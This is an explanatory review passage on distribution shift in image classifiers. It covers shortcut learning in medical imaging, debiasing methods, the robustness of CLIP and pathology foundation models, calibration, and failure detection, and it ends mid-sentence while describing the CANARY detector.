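As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the network did better on the internal test and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each of its figures is uncertain by about nine points either way. The gap between internal and external results was still statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets, and absent in the balanced one.

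Shortcuts may not explain every difference in the first table. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

A classifier may still learn a shortcut when it is trained and used in one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without an error in 6,254 images. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they went back and looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency department patients (32.8%), so a classifier could use differences between the scanners to help predict pneumonia.

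### COVID-19 and the source of the dataset

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and some developers took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek of the University of Washington calls this *worst-case confounding*, because a network can separate the two classes perfectly by learning which collection an image comes from.

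Janizek, Alex DeGrave and Su-In Lee rebuilt classifiers of this kind to find out what they had learned. According to their department, the Allen School (2021), the networks did well on held-out images from the original collections, but their accuracy halved on images that stood in for new hospitals. The team expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on one showed a similar fall.

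A drop in accuracy does not identify the feature responsible, so the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers then swapped the written text between positive and negative X-rays and found that the networks' performance depended on it. They also used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse, and the classifiers usually misclassified the altered images. Across the hundreds of networks audited, changing the data made a large difference, while changing the architecture made little.

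Some datasets contain more shortcuts than others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one possible shortcut. The networks for sharpness and contrast could tell positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* retested published classifiers on data from several hospitals and got results that contradicted the original papers, many of which had reported AUROCs above 90%.

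DeGrave thought that few if any doctors had relied on these classifiers, because laboratories usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a PCR test. But at least one of the faulty classifiers, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Tumour patches and the colour of the stain

Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it under a microscope, and the colour varies between laboratories. Delzer and Bender took images from two hospitals in the tumour-patch dataset Camelyon17, one with pinkish slides and one with more purple slides. They chose 1,000 patches so that 98% of the healthy ones were pink and 98% of the cancerous ones were purple. Something similar could happen by accident if one hospital mainly did screening and the other mainly treated cancer.

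The network scored 99.0% on the 200 validation patches. On 6,800 test patches, split equally among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group. Its two validation errors were a faint clue that a developer looking only at the overall score would miss. Only four of the 200 validation patches broke the colour pattern, two healthy and two cancerous, and the network misclassified both patches in one of those pairs.

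Training accuracy was no help either. It was 100% even for patches that broke the pattern, because the training set had only 16 of them and the network could memorise them.

The 98% correlation is deliberately severe, and the training set of 800 images is small. With a milder imbalance, in which only the cancerous patches came mostly from one hospital, accuracy was 88.5% in validation and 75.4% on the balanced test.

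### Failures without a shortcut

A classifier that has learned the right features can still fail when the image has lost information it needs. If the camera at the second pill factory is out of focus, round and oval pills become harder to tell apart, and even the shape classifier will fall below 85%. The low-resolution scanner that blurs small tumours out of sight causes the same problem.

Classifiers can fail on subtypes that were rare or absent in training, even when the images are sharp. Suppose 1% of the A pills and B pills at the first factory are capsules, which look unlike the rest, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. These errors lower its test accuracy by one percentage point. If capsules make up 20% of production at the second factory, they lower its accuracy there by 20 points. The classifier fails because it had too few examples to learn what capsules look like, not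 because it relied on a misleading colour.

These causes need different remedies, such as a better camera, more photographs of capsules, or training images in which colour and pill type vary independently. To find the cause, a developer can change one thing at a time, as DeGrave's team did with the text on X-rays. If recolouring a pill changes the predicted label, the classifier relies on colour. If refocusing the camera restores accuracy, blurred images caused the errors. Counting errors separately for each subtype shows whether capsules account for them, but this requires labelled images.

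The causes also combine. In the Camelyon17 experiment, purple healthy patches were both rare and misleadingly coloured. Zech and colleagues suspect that shrinking X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels removes medically useful detail and so makes networks rely more on confounding features.

### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the pill example, the wrong classifier scored higher on the test. Sometimes the right and wrong classifiers score the same. Suppose each pill also has a letter stamped on it, and the letter gives the right answer for 95% of photographs at both factories. A classifier that uses only the letter and one that uses only colour both score 95% at the first factory. At the second, the letter classifier still scores 95%, but the colour classifier scores 10%. Their average training penalties are also equal, so which one a developer gets could depend on the random numbers that set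 the network's initial weights.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as *underspecified* if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out source images but behave differently in use. These differences can be large, as in the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found on Camelyon17 among classifiers with equal source accuracy. DeGrave audited hundreds of networks for a related reason. Researchers often publish instructions for training a classifier but not the trained classifier, and because training is partly random, the same instructions can produce a range of classifiers.

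To choose between the two pill classifiers, the developer needs labelled photographs from another factory, or edited ones in which the colour and the letter indicate different pills.

### Correcting a classifier, and checking the correction

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the same biased networks:

- *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group (here, each combination of hospital and diagnosis).
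- *Group DRO* retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's features that represents the shortcut and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* finds the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it.
- *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* alters images until the network's answer changes. An expert then picks out the altered images whose true class is still the same, and the network trains on those as well. In the experiments, an unbiased network stood in for the expert.

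The table shows accuracy on the Camelyon17 test patches, averaged over the four groups.

| Method | Severe imbalance | Milder imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 78.7% | 75.4% |

All five methods helped under the severe imbalance, but the two that had helped most made no improvement under the milder one. A developer without a large balanced test set would have to choose among them using validation images. Ordinary validation accuracy still favours models that use the shortcut, because 98% of the images follow it. Averaging accuracy over the four groups avoids this, but each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moved the average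 by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender call selection on this basis inherently unreliable.

Trying many settings also tends to inflate the best validation score. Suppose a rare group has only two validation images, and a corrected classifier labels half of the group's images correctly in general. It has a one in four chance of getting both validation images right and scoring 100%. If a developer tries ten settings with this same accuracy, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% on the group is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

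Using any of the methods except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation also requires knowing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with a tool that groups images by the regions that influenced the network. On the severely imbalanced Camelyon17 patches, the tool picked out a few images with a black bar across them but missed the difference in stain.

Collecting training images from several sources can help, because a developer can look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model. It proves, under an assumption about which computing problems are hard, that in some cases the data contain enough information to identify the stable feature but no reasonably fast algorithm can find it. It also defines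 a number γ that measures how much the shortcut varies between sources. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not separate the stable features from the shortcut. For one type of shift, the number of images needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number. Photographs from two pill factories that use opposite colours can therefore be more useful than photographs from ten factories that all make their A pills white.

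## Do large pretrained vision models still fail this way?

The networks in the previous section learned one task from images from only a few sources. Many developers now start from a *large pretrained model*, which someone else has trained on millions or billions of varied images. This variety should in principle weaken shortcuts. If the training photographs came from thousands of pill factories, colour would no longer predict the kind of pill, so training would favour shape.

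### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists.

To use CLIP as a classifier, you write a short text for each class. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, did this with PathGen-CLIP, a version of CLIP for tissue images. Their text for the tumour class was "An H&E image of a tumor patch", and the other text differed only in having "normal" in place of "tumor" (H&E is the standard tissue stain). If v is the list for the image and tₖ the list for the text of class k, the model computes their *cosine similarity*:

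sₖ = (v · tₖ) / (‖v‖ ‖tₖ‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The model multiplies each similarity by a fixed scale α and applies softmax to the results, as an ordinary classifier does to its logits.

Suppose α is 100 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the tumour text and 0.27 to the normal one. The scaled difference is 3, so the model labels the image "tumour" with 95% confidence. As in an ordinary classifier, confidence depends only on the difference, so similarities of 0.10 and 0.07 would give the same result. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) notes that CLIP-style models can compute a high similarity between an image and the wrong label.

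Adding a class only takes another line of text. Researchers call this *zero-shot classification*, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

### Accuracy above the line

On many shifts, a classifier's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy through the line that Miller and colleagues measured. *Effective robustness* is the amount by which a classifier beats that prediction:

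effective robustness = target accuracy − Φ(u · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + v)

Researchers fit u and v to ordinary classifiers, usually ones trained only on ImageNet. In the mild shift invented earlier, the line predicts 78% target accuracy for a classifier with 90% source accuracy. If that classifier scored 84% in the target domain, its effective robustness would be 6 points. Another classifier with 95% source accuracy and 87% target accuracy would have an effective robustness of zero, although it would be more accurate in both domains.

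CLIP was far more accurate on shifted images than the trend for ImageNet-trained classifiers would predict. Its ViT-B/32 version scored 63% on ImageNet and 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes. An ImageNet-trained classifier with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score only about 14% on the drawings.

### Varied training images or familiar test images?

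Earlier research had traced most of this gain to CLIP's training images but had not explained why they helped. They might be varied enough to teach features that work everywhere. Or they might include many drawings like those in the test set, in which case ImageNet-Sketch is a new domain for an ImageNet classifier but not for CLIP.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images on which others had retrained CLIP. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the drawings that had no close match in LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

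The team then removed the advantage. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing, so that what remained was no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet was. They retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images and repeated the procedure for other test sets. To make training affordable, they started from 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images.

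| Training images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too similar to Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on the drawings fell by about 5 points but stayed about 30 points above the line. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's effective robustness on this test.

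The experiment does not show that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data. If the test image is a drawing of a dog, the procedure deletes very similar drawings of dogs but leaves drawings of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove all drawings, partly because it is unclear what counts as one (such as a tattoo or a sketch printed on a mug). The number of training images doesn't seem to explain CLIP's accuracy either, since accuracy on a test set did not fall when they deleted the half of the 200 million images that least resembled it.

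### Which shifted test sets are still hard

Newer models have made some of the old test sets obsolete. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the zero-shot classification performance of recent models, including Meta's PE-Core, Google's SigLIP 2 and their own IronViT. The first row of the table gives Mayilvahanan and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's CLIP, a smaller model.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketch |
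|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 63.4% | 56.0% | 69.2% | 31.4% | 42.3% |
| PE-Core-L | 83.6% | 77.9% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.8% | 77.8% | 95.8% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| IronViT-Softmax | 83.3% | 76.9% | 94.1% | 82.0% | 71.2% |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are now largely solved. PE-Core-L and SigLIP 2 even score higher on both than on ImageNet itself, but *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) points out that the scores are not directly comparable because each of the two sets has only 200 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

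Accuracy still drops on the other two sets, but by less than it did for earlier models. PNASNet, the best ImageNet classifier in Recht and colleagues' study, fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on ImageNet-V2. PE-Core-L has almost the same ImageNet accuracy and falls only to 77.9%. On the drawings it is still 10 points below its ImageNet score. ImageNet accuracy also doesn't determine accuracy on the other sets. PE-Core-L and IronViT-Softmax are within half a point of each other on ImageNet but 8 points apart on ImageNet-A.

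The newest multimodal models, which answer written questions about images, also score lower on puzzles designated as out-of-distribution. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. These are not classification tasks, and the models had no special training on either set, so part of the gap may exist only because the out-of-distribution puzzles are harder.

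### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

Nobody can list all the shortcuts in a training set of billions of images. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from mistakes instead:

1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 that it answered wrongly.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 mistakes that a misleading feature might explain. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
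3. For each of these, an image generator produced ten new images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. If the question was about the weather, for example, ten images might show a person with an umbrella in bright sunshine and ten a sunny scene with no umbrella.
4. The team kept an example if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

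This left 124 examples, which make up the SpuriVerse benchmark. In one, the models mistake a person walking with ski poles for a skier. The team tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and compared their results with those on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
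| Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original images. GPT-4o's low score there means little, because the team selected the images from its mistakes. Models from other companies made many of the same mistakes, which is more informative because it suggests that they had learned similar associations. The gap between the last two columns is harder to interpret, because the ordinary questions differ in other ways besides lacking a misleading feature.

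SpuriVerse shows that such failures exist, but it was not designed to measure how common they are. Its 124 examples make up about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes. This is a minimum, because the screening relied on GPT-4o to identify its own shortcuts and may have missed many.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42%. Further training produced a larger gain. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the shortcuts, its accuracy on other shortcuts rose from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. The team concludes that models depend on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy, as the pill classifier depended on colour.

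### Hospital signatures in pathology models

A *pathology foundation model* is a network trained on a large collection of tissue images, usually without diagnostic labels. Other developers train small classifiers on its features, which takes far fewer labelled slides than training a network from scratch. If the hospital a slide came from can be inferred from the features, every classifier built on them could use the hospital as a shortcut, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did.

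The features of large pathology models do reveal which hospital an image came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on image patches from the Camelyon collection. They predicted each patch's hospital from the patches with the most similar features, and were right 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The same method distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy.

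Since the features contain both kinds of information, Grisi and colleagues asked which one has more influence on how similar two patches are. For each patch, let a be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from other hospitals. Let b be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the other tissue type from the same hospital. Their margin is

(b − a) / (b + a)

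If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, and tissue type separates the patches more than hospital does. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the margin is −0.2, and a tumour patch lies closer to normal tissue from its own hospital than to tumours from other hospitals.

Every model had patches with negative margins, and the share at or below zero ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Specialised training did not guarantee a good result. DINOv2-B, which was trained on natural images, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models.

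A hospital signature does harm only if a classifier uses it. The team tested this by training simple classifiers on the features while making the hospital increasingly predictive of the diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation on Camelyon of 0.88 for hospitals in the training data and 0.64 for new ones, where other differences also affect accuracy. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) had found a similar pattern in ten models. Classifiers confused one cancer type with another because of similar-looking images of the wrong type from the same hospital.

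Developers can reduce the effect without retraining the large model. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) penalised the small classifiers during training for sensitivity to technical variation. In tests with eight foundation models and 27,042 slides, the penalties made the classifiers more robust and more accurate. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

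### How much does scale help?

The rise on ImageNet-A from 31% to 90% shows that larger models and training sets can help, but whether they solve the problem depends on the task. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, trained small classifiers on the features of ten pathology models. They first mixed all hospitals and scanners in training and testing, then held out one hospital or one scanner at a time. The table shows the range of the resulting changes in accuracy across the ten models.

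| Task | New hospital | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or benign (bowel slides) | −0.9 to +0.6 points | −1.8 to +0.3 points |
| Four tissue types (breast patches) | −8.8 to −3.6 points | −10.9 to −5.6 points |

The results on the first task are close to what advocates of scale would predict. On the second, performance fell most in telling non-invasive from invasive tissue, a distinction that can affect the staging and treatment of breast cancer. Virchow2, the most robust model overall, mistook 2.8% of non-invasive patches for invasive ones in the mixed test and 14.1% on new scanners. For Phikon-v2 the share rose from 3.9% to 30.4%.

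Model size did not predict robustness among the ten models, although the largest had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. In SpuriVerse, too, the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on the original images, despite doing better on ordinary questions. Size helped a little on the ImageNet test sets, where PE-Core-G scored 1.7 points higher than its smaller version, PE-Core-L, on ImageNet and 1.9 points higher on average over the four shifted sets.

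Large pretrained models can do worse at some hospitals even when the task is only to tell tumour from normal tissue. PathGen-CLIP was trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text, none of them from the Camelyon17 dataset. Unlike the bowel classifiers, it had no training on labelled slides for the task. When Guan and Zhou ran it on Camelyon17, its AUROC was about 25 points lower at one hospital than at the three reference hospitals, but 3 to 5 points higher at another. Both hospitals' images differed strongly from the reference images, so a test for unfamiliar images would have flagged both.

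### When nobody knows the source domain

Few developers of pretrained models publish a full list of their training images, so a hospital that builds on such a model usually can't compare new images with the source domain, as it could with a classifier it trained itself. Its staff may not know whether their scanner, stain or patient group is new to the model.

Benchmark scores are also harder to trust when a model may have been trained on the test slides. The breast images in Akebli and Della Mea's study include slides from 164 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive that many pathology models were trained on. The developers have not reported which slides they used, so the overlap is unknown, and the losses on new slides could be larger than those in the table. Grisi and colleagues found that Midnight-12k, trained only on TCGA, ranked seventh of 20 on Camelyon but first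 on a benchmark made from TCGA slides, possibly because of overlap. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because other models trained on TCGA had no comparable advantage.

The problem is worse for models that also read text. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) warns that if a test case and its report were both in the training data, a correct answer may come from the memorised report instead of the image.

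New images can be compared with a reference other than the missing training data. Guan and Zhou assumed that PathGen-CLIP was already in use and working as expected at the first three Camelyon17 hospitals, and compared later images with images from those hospitals. A hospital could do the same with its own early images, but it would first need labels for some of them to confirm that the model was working at that time.

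## Does a classifier's confidence reveal its mistakes?

A hospital that cannot compare its images with the source domain still receives a confidence score with every prediction. Wrong predictions tend to have lower scores than right ones, and few proposed alternatives are better at identifying mistakes. But the score becomes less reliable under distribution shift, because many of the new mistakes have high confidence.

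### High confidence far from the training data

The confidence of a classifier with two classes depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

If the offsets in the last layer are zero, multiplying every feature by some factor multiplies the gap g by the same factor. For example, doubling every feature of an image with a gap of 1 gives a gap of 2.

| Features multiplied by | Logit gap | Confidence |
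|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

The evidence for the label has not improved. The features have only moved further from those of the training images.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a similar result for whole networks, starting from the pixels. The result covers networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus an offset.

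Now multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing factor α. The input moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, the logit of class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are the weights and offset for that class in the region. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls further ahead as α grows, and its confidence approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting image, provided no two classes have identical weights in a region.

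Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up images of random noise until a network assigned some label 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence.

Confidence was lower on photographs from other datasets, but still far too high. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms, although none of its ten labels is right for a house number or a classroom.

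Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network on noise and penalising high confidence there. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26% and accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, but confidence on images of classrooms stayed at 74%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead proposes adding an extra class, which in ReLU networks provably comes to dominate the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

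A classifier can also make confident mistakes on target images close to the training data, when they closely resemble training images of the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues found examples in photographs from a New York cancer centre whose images they had left out of training. Some malignant lesions there were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. Their features lay among those of benign lesions, and the network labelled them benign with high confidence.

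### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is the most common way to correct confidence after training. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average training penalty on labelled validation images. With T = 2, the logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. The label stays the same because division does not change the order of the logits. Confidence can still become extreme far from the training data, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after division by T.

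Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the difference between accuracy and confidence over the bins. If bin m contains nₘ of the n predictions, the *expected calibration error* is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The ECE is at least the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence, so in the invented skin-lesion example it is at least 19 points at the clinic.

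Fitting T on the company's own images would hardly have helped that clinic. Average confidence on those images was already within a percentage point of accuracy, so the best T would probably be close to 1 and leave the clinic's scores almost unchanged.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of synthetic damage, each at five levels of severity. With temperature scaling, the calibration error was low under mild damage but rose steeply as the damage increased. It rose less for *ensembles*, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The ensembles' larger total size doesn't explain their advantage, because doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy damage.

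In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real shifts. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, with target images such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new places. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whatever correction the team applied afterwards. In a separate check, the team attributed this improvement to pretraining rather than model size. Ensembles also improved calibration.

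For single classifiers, adding photographs of textures to the images used to fit the temperature improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even though the textures had nothing to do with mammograms or tissue. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With the textures added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift.

The textures probably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. That would explain why calibration on source images often got worse. Suppose the skin-lesion company lowered all its scores by ten points. Average confidence would be 83% at the source, nine points below accuracy, and 80% at the clinic, nine points above accuracy. If accuracy at the clinic had been 89% instead of 71%, the original scores would have been almost right there, and the correction would have made them nine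 points too low. The company can't tell which case it is in without labels from the clinic.

The textures often harmed ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results by starting from pretrained models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each one and averaging their outputs.

Temperature scaling also treats each validation label as certain, even when people disagree about the image. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. The effect was small for these photographs but much larger for a language task on which people disagree more.

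### Accepting some predictions and rejecting others

Good calibration does not identify individual mistakes. Failure detection requires scores that rank right predictions above wrong ones, and temperature scaling hardly changes the ranking. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones on four image datasets. The average AUROC was 87.6% both before and after temperature scaling.

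*Selective classification* uses the ranking by accepting only predictions whose score reaches a threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of predictions it accepts, and *risk* is the error rate among those. Suppose a classifier labels five images, and its predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Wrong predictions accepted | Risk |
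|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The average of the five risks, 20%, is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC. Lower is better. If the two wrong predictions had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 13%, the best possible for a classifier with this accuracy. The other 7 points, called the *excess AURC*, come from imperfect ranking.

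Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC over AUROC because AUROC doesn't measure how many mistakes the classifier makes. Some methods change the classifier as well as its confidence scores. Such a method could raise AUROC by causing many extra mistakes that all get low confidence, even though this makes the system worse.

Choosing the threshold τ requires labels. A company might use its labelled source images to pick the threshold at which only 2% of accepted predictions are wrong. At a new clinic, far more of the accepted predictions could be wrong at the same threshold, and the software would still report only how many images it had accepted.

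### Unfamiliar images are not the same as wrong predictions

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of identifying images that do not resemble the source domain. A classifier can label these images correctly and mislabel images that do resemble the source domain, so this detection does not reliably catch failures, although researchers often present it as a way to do so.

Suppose a clinic takes 500 photographs with its old camera and 500 with a new one. The classifier is right on 92% of the old camera's images and 90% of the new one's, so it makes 40 mistakes on the old camera's images and 50 on the new one's. A perfect out-of-distribution detector flags all 500 images from the new camera. Staff who review the flagged images will catch 50 mistakes, recheck 450 correct predictions and miss the 40 mistakes on the old camera's images. If they had reviewed 500 images chosen at random, they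 would have caught about 45 mistakes.

The usual test for these detectors measures how well they separate new images from old ones, so it would still give this one a perfect score. Jaeger and colleagues object that most of the detectors' developers state a different purpose. The test makes more sense for images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong.

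Jaeger and colleagues compared methods for catching failures from four research fields, whose researchers had seldom compared results with each other, and found that plain softmax confidence was the best overall. They tested the methods on the same mistakes. The test images included tissue slides from new hospitals, wildlife photographs from new places, photographs with synthetic damage, and images of classes that weren't on the classifier's list.

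Bungert and colleagues repeated the comparison on four medical tasks with nine methods. The table gives the AURC of plain confidence, with the lowest AURC of the nine methods in brackets. "New source" means a new clinic, image collection or laboratory batch, and "new subtype" means a kind of lesion or nodule that was missing from the training data.

| Task | No shift | Synthetic damage | New source | New subtype |
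|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% (14.4%) | 18.6% (17.9%) | 23.1% (22.1%) | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% (0.5%) | 0.9% (0.9%) | 0.8% (0.8%) | 49.3% (45.5%) |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% (7.5%) | 55.6% (54.3%) | 32.4% (31.8%) | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% (4.0%) | 8.2% (7.1%) | not tested | 12.1% (11.5%) |

For skin lesions, confidence seemed to reveal the classifier's mistakes very well until it was given new kinds of lesion. The AURC then rose to 49%, about what random guessing between "benign" and "malignant" would give. Choosing the best method afterwards would have lowered it by only four points, and that choice requires labels.

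The best method overall ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and averaged the results. It improved only slightly on plain confidence. Other methods were erratic. One ranked first on skin images from one clinic but did badly on those from another, so success at one clinic is weak evidence that a method will work at the next. The team concluded that none of the nine methods could reliably prevent silent failures.

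### Adding what confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim asked what information in the network's features could improve on confidence. Small changes to the features affect confidence along only one direction in feature space. In ViT-B/16, small changes along the other 767 directions leave confidence almost unchanged.

Most of this unused information did not help. One score measures how far an image's features are from those of training images. When this distance was the only score, using only training images of the predicted class, instead of all classes, improved the detection of mistakes by 5.6 points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the distance was combined with confidence. Confidence already reflects how well the features separate the classes.

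Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring distances. It needs no further training of the network and works in four steps:

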